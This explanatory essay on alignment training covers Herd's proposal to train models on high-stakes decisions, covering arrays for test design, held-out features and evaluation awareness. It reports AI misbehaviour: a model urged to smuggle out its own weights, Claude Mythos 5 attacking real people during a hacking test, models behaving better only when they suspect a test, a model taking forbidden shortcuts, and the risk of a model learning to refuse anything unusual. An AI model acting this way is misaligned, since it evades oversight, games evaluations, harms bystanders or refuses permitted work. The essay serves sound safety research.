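He gives three examples of decisions. In one, a user argues that the model should smuggle out a copy of its parameters to prevent a disaster. In another, a strong argument leads to the conclusion that the model's real goal is something other than being a helpful assistant. In the third, the model realizes it could influence people to run the world in a way that nearly everyone would prefer. A program would generate many versions of each, varying the details, the length and how much the model can reason before it answers. These examples could be a small share of the training data.

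Herd explains why it matters where the gaps are by describing a network that learns to recognize forks. He pictures the training data as an island:

- **A lake:** the network has seen forks with three and five tines and now meets one with four. Training examples surround the gap.
- **A bay:** it has seen forks with three to five tines and now meets one with two or six. The material, shape and viewing angle are all familiar, but the number of tines is outside the range it has seen.
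- **The open sea:** it meets a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table.

Herd's example of a case far outside the training data is training a chatbot and hoping that it will run the world. A case is easier to overlook when it resembles the training data in almost every respect but is far outside it in the one that matters.

A two-dimensional picture of training data overstates how much the data covers, because new cases can differ along many more dimensions. Suppose training covers 90 percent of the cases a model will meet along each of ten independent dimensions. Only 35 percent of new cases then fall within the covered range on all ten. With a hundred dimensions, only about one in 38,000 does. With that many dimensions, nearly every new case is outside the training data in some respect, so a developer has to find which dimensions affect behaviour.

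The proposal also needs contrasting examples, which Herd doesn't discuss. The right response to each of his three examples is presumably to decline, and a model trained only on such cases could learn to decline anything unusual. A trainer could pair the first example with one in which an authorized engineer asks for a routine backup of the same parameters and the model helps.

### Herd's doubts and his readers' objection

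Herd doesn't expect broader training to solve alignment. Broader training doesn't directly address the concern that a model might end up with an objective of its own, and like other methods, it could seem to work and then fail when the stakes are highest. He worries most about training a model to reach conclusions about its own goals. If most of its training rewarded seeking power, and a final stage taught it to conclude that it was a helpful assistant who would never seek power, the final stage would amount to a lie, and a model that reasons well might notice. But if there were no strong arguments for a different goal, the same training might settle the question of what the model's goals are.

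One reader objected that Anthropic seemed to have tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being evaluated. The reader thought the hard part was measurement, which needs a "hold out" set of cases that training has not covered. If a developer trains a model on blackmail scenarios, a good score on another blackmail scenario is weak evidence about its behavior in other situations. The model may also have learned to recognize such scenarios as tests.

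Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired and called this bad news for alignment in general, since the alternative is to avoid training on the most important decisions and hope that good behaviour extends to them. He suggested that the examples were too few and too similar in form, and thought more varied contexts should help, though he wasn't sure how much. His uncertainty seems justified, since other experiments with varied data have had mixed results.

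### Ten features and six cases

Once a developer has a list of features, she has to decide how many combinations to cover. Suppose the list has ten features, each either present or absent. Changing one feature at a time takes 11 cases (the starting case and ten variations), while covering every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The 11 cases can miss a fault that depends on two features together. Suppose the assistant refuses to mislead customers unless the request both comes from a manager and is urgent:

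| Misleading request | Not urgent | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| From junior staff | refuses | refuses |
| From a manager | refuses | complies |

If the starting case is a non-urgent request from junior staff, changing one feature at a time never tests the bottom right cell, an urgent request from a manager. The assistant can then pass every test even though it will still lie for a manager whose request is urgent.

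Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. They use covering arrays, which are lists of test cases in which every combination of settings for any two features (or any three, or more) occurs at least once. For pairs of yes-or-no features, Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, give a result from the 1970s for the smallest possible number of cases. N cases are enough for k features if

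k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Five cases can cover C(4, 3) = 4 features, and six can cover C(5, 3) = 10. The developer therefore needs exactly six:

| Feature | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| From a manager | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
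| Urgent | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Long | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Has typing errors | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| About a costly item | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tools available | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Late in a conversation | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gives a reason | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Not in English | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

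The table follows a construction in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn). Every feature is absent in case 1 and present in three of the other five cases, and no two features have the same three. Any two sets of three cases out of five overlap, so any two features are both present in at least one case. Each set also contains a case that the other lacks, so each feature also appears without the other. Both are absent in case 1.

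If the developer writes a misleading and an honest version of each case, she has 12 requests. None of the ten features is confounded with honesty, and every pair of settings occurs with both right answers. The assistant that lies for managers in a hurry fails the misleading versions of cases 2 and 3. The number of cases needed also grows slowly with the number of features, since ten cases are enough for 126 features.

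A failure is harder to trace when several features change at once than when only one does. Six pairs of settings, including "formal and urgent" and "from a manager and in English", occur only in cases 2 and 3, so the developer would have to follow up by changing one feature at a time. Six cases also can't contain all eight combinations of any three features. Sarkar and Colbourn cite research on real software in which testing all pairs would have found about 70 percent of faults, and testing all triples about 90 percent. Nobody knows whether faults in a language model depend on so few features.

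For training, the six cases are better treated as templates. A model can memorize a few exceptions without learning the value, so each template would need many requests with different wording and content.

### Features nobody thought of

A covering array can't help with a feature that the trainer hasn't listed. When a reader of Herd's proposal asked how to identify the relevant dimensions of text, Herd replied that he didn't know and didn't think anyone else did. He suggested that a model may have learned finer distinctions than its trainers intend, such as between honesty in general and honesty when someone can tell whether it is lying. Training that rewards honesty might mostly strengthen the second.

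A developer can estimate the risk from features she hasn't thought of by keeping a known feature constant throughout training, varying the others, and then testing whether the model still behaves well when that feature changes. Repeating this with each known feature shows how often good behaviour extends to a feature that training never varied.

The estimate is rough. A model that passed all ten tests could still fail on up to about 26 percent of similar features, at 95 percent confidence. That calculation treats the ten as a random sample of all the features that matter, which they aren't. Features that everyone overlooks may differ systematically from those that come to mind. A model can also do well on average and have a serious gap, as with the guard models that caught many kinds of unsafe behaviour but almost no insecure code.

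If a developer sees a failure on a held-out feature, adds examples that vary that feature and tests it again, the second result no longer measures how the model handles features she didn't anticipate. She needs to reserve some features for a final test and leave the training unchanged afterwards, which is difficult if that test reveals a fault.

### Power that is too dangerous to vary

Some features are known but unsafe to vary. A developer can't give a model real control over a power grid to see whether the model abuses it. She can simulate the grid, but then nobody can get hurt in any example where the model has great power.

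A model may treat the difference between real and simulated situations as important, and may misjudge which kind it is in. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a test of hacking ability, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about simulation therefore explains only part of the behaviour.

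A developer could raise the real stakes in small steps that are easy to reverse. The shop might let its assistant approve refunds of up to £10, then £100, and check whether it behaves worse. This would reveal a gradual trend, but not a change that happens only at a level of power nobody has tried. Beyond the highest level tested, the developer can only limit what the model is able to do.

### When every safety example looks like a test

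The same problem arises in a subtler form if safety training always looks like a test, because "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" then fit the examples equally well. Training scenarios often resemble tests because they have an invented company, a dramatic dilemma and a convenient opportunity to misbehave.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and this suspicion affects their behaviour. In 96 percent of runs during AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding such awareness reduced that behaviour.

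A blogger ran a simple version of the one-feature test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at a task. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work tentative, since it took a couple of days and used the line that had looked the most revealing in earlier tests. But a fall of 27 points is large, and the test shows that a developer can check for this confound with little work.

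Matched contrasts don't fully solve the problem. Adding helpful answers to harmless requests that also look like tests would rule out "refuse whatever looks like a test" but not "refuse only if the request is harmful and looks like a test". As in the shop example, ruling out the second rule requires the generalization pattern, which here means including refusals of harmful requests that don't look like tests.

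Requests that don't look like tests are hard to write, because the developer has to remove every sign of a test, including signs that only the model detects. She could base the examples on real conversations. She could also state in half of the examples that they are tests, and require the same behaviour in both halves. But if the model treats the other half as tests too, the training includes no examples that it treats as real.

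Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic should measure it. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, but cheema objects that the company published little about whether that awareness made the choices better or worse. Without that information, a good score on a safety test is hard to interpret.

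### Which differences should matter?

All these methods assume that the trainer knows the right response to each case. Whenever she varies a feature, she also decides whether the response should change with it. Nobody is likely to object to her choice about the tone of a request, but choices about other features are more controversial.

Suppose a customer's partner has bought her a camera as a surprise, and staff ask the assistant to tell her that the camera is out of stock. Some people would say the kind motive makes this lie acceptable, and others would say an assistant should never lie to a customer. To write a matched pair that differs only in the motive, the trainer has to decide whether the motive changes the right response, and no experiment on the model can settle that. The same problem arose with the siblings' ice cream in the lesson about fairness.

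A developer can at least find out where people disagree. Several people with different views could label each pair independently, and she could train on the pairs where they agree. She would then need to decide explicitly how to handle the disputed pairs, perhaps in the model spec, where others can criticize the decision. The model would still respond to such cases according to its defaults if she left them out, so omitting them would not be neutral.

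Herd suggests a simpler target, "follow the instructions of these particular people." He thinks it has sharper boundaries than most values, so a model should generalize it more reliably. That may be true, but it leaves the moral question to whoever gives the instructions, and in the shop those are the staff who want the assistant to lie.
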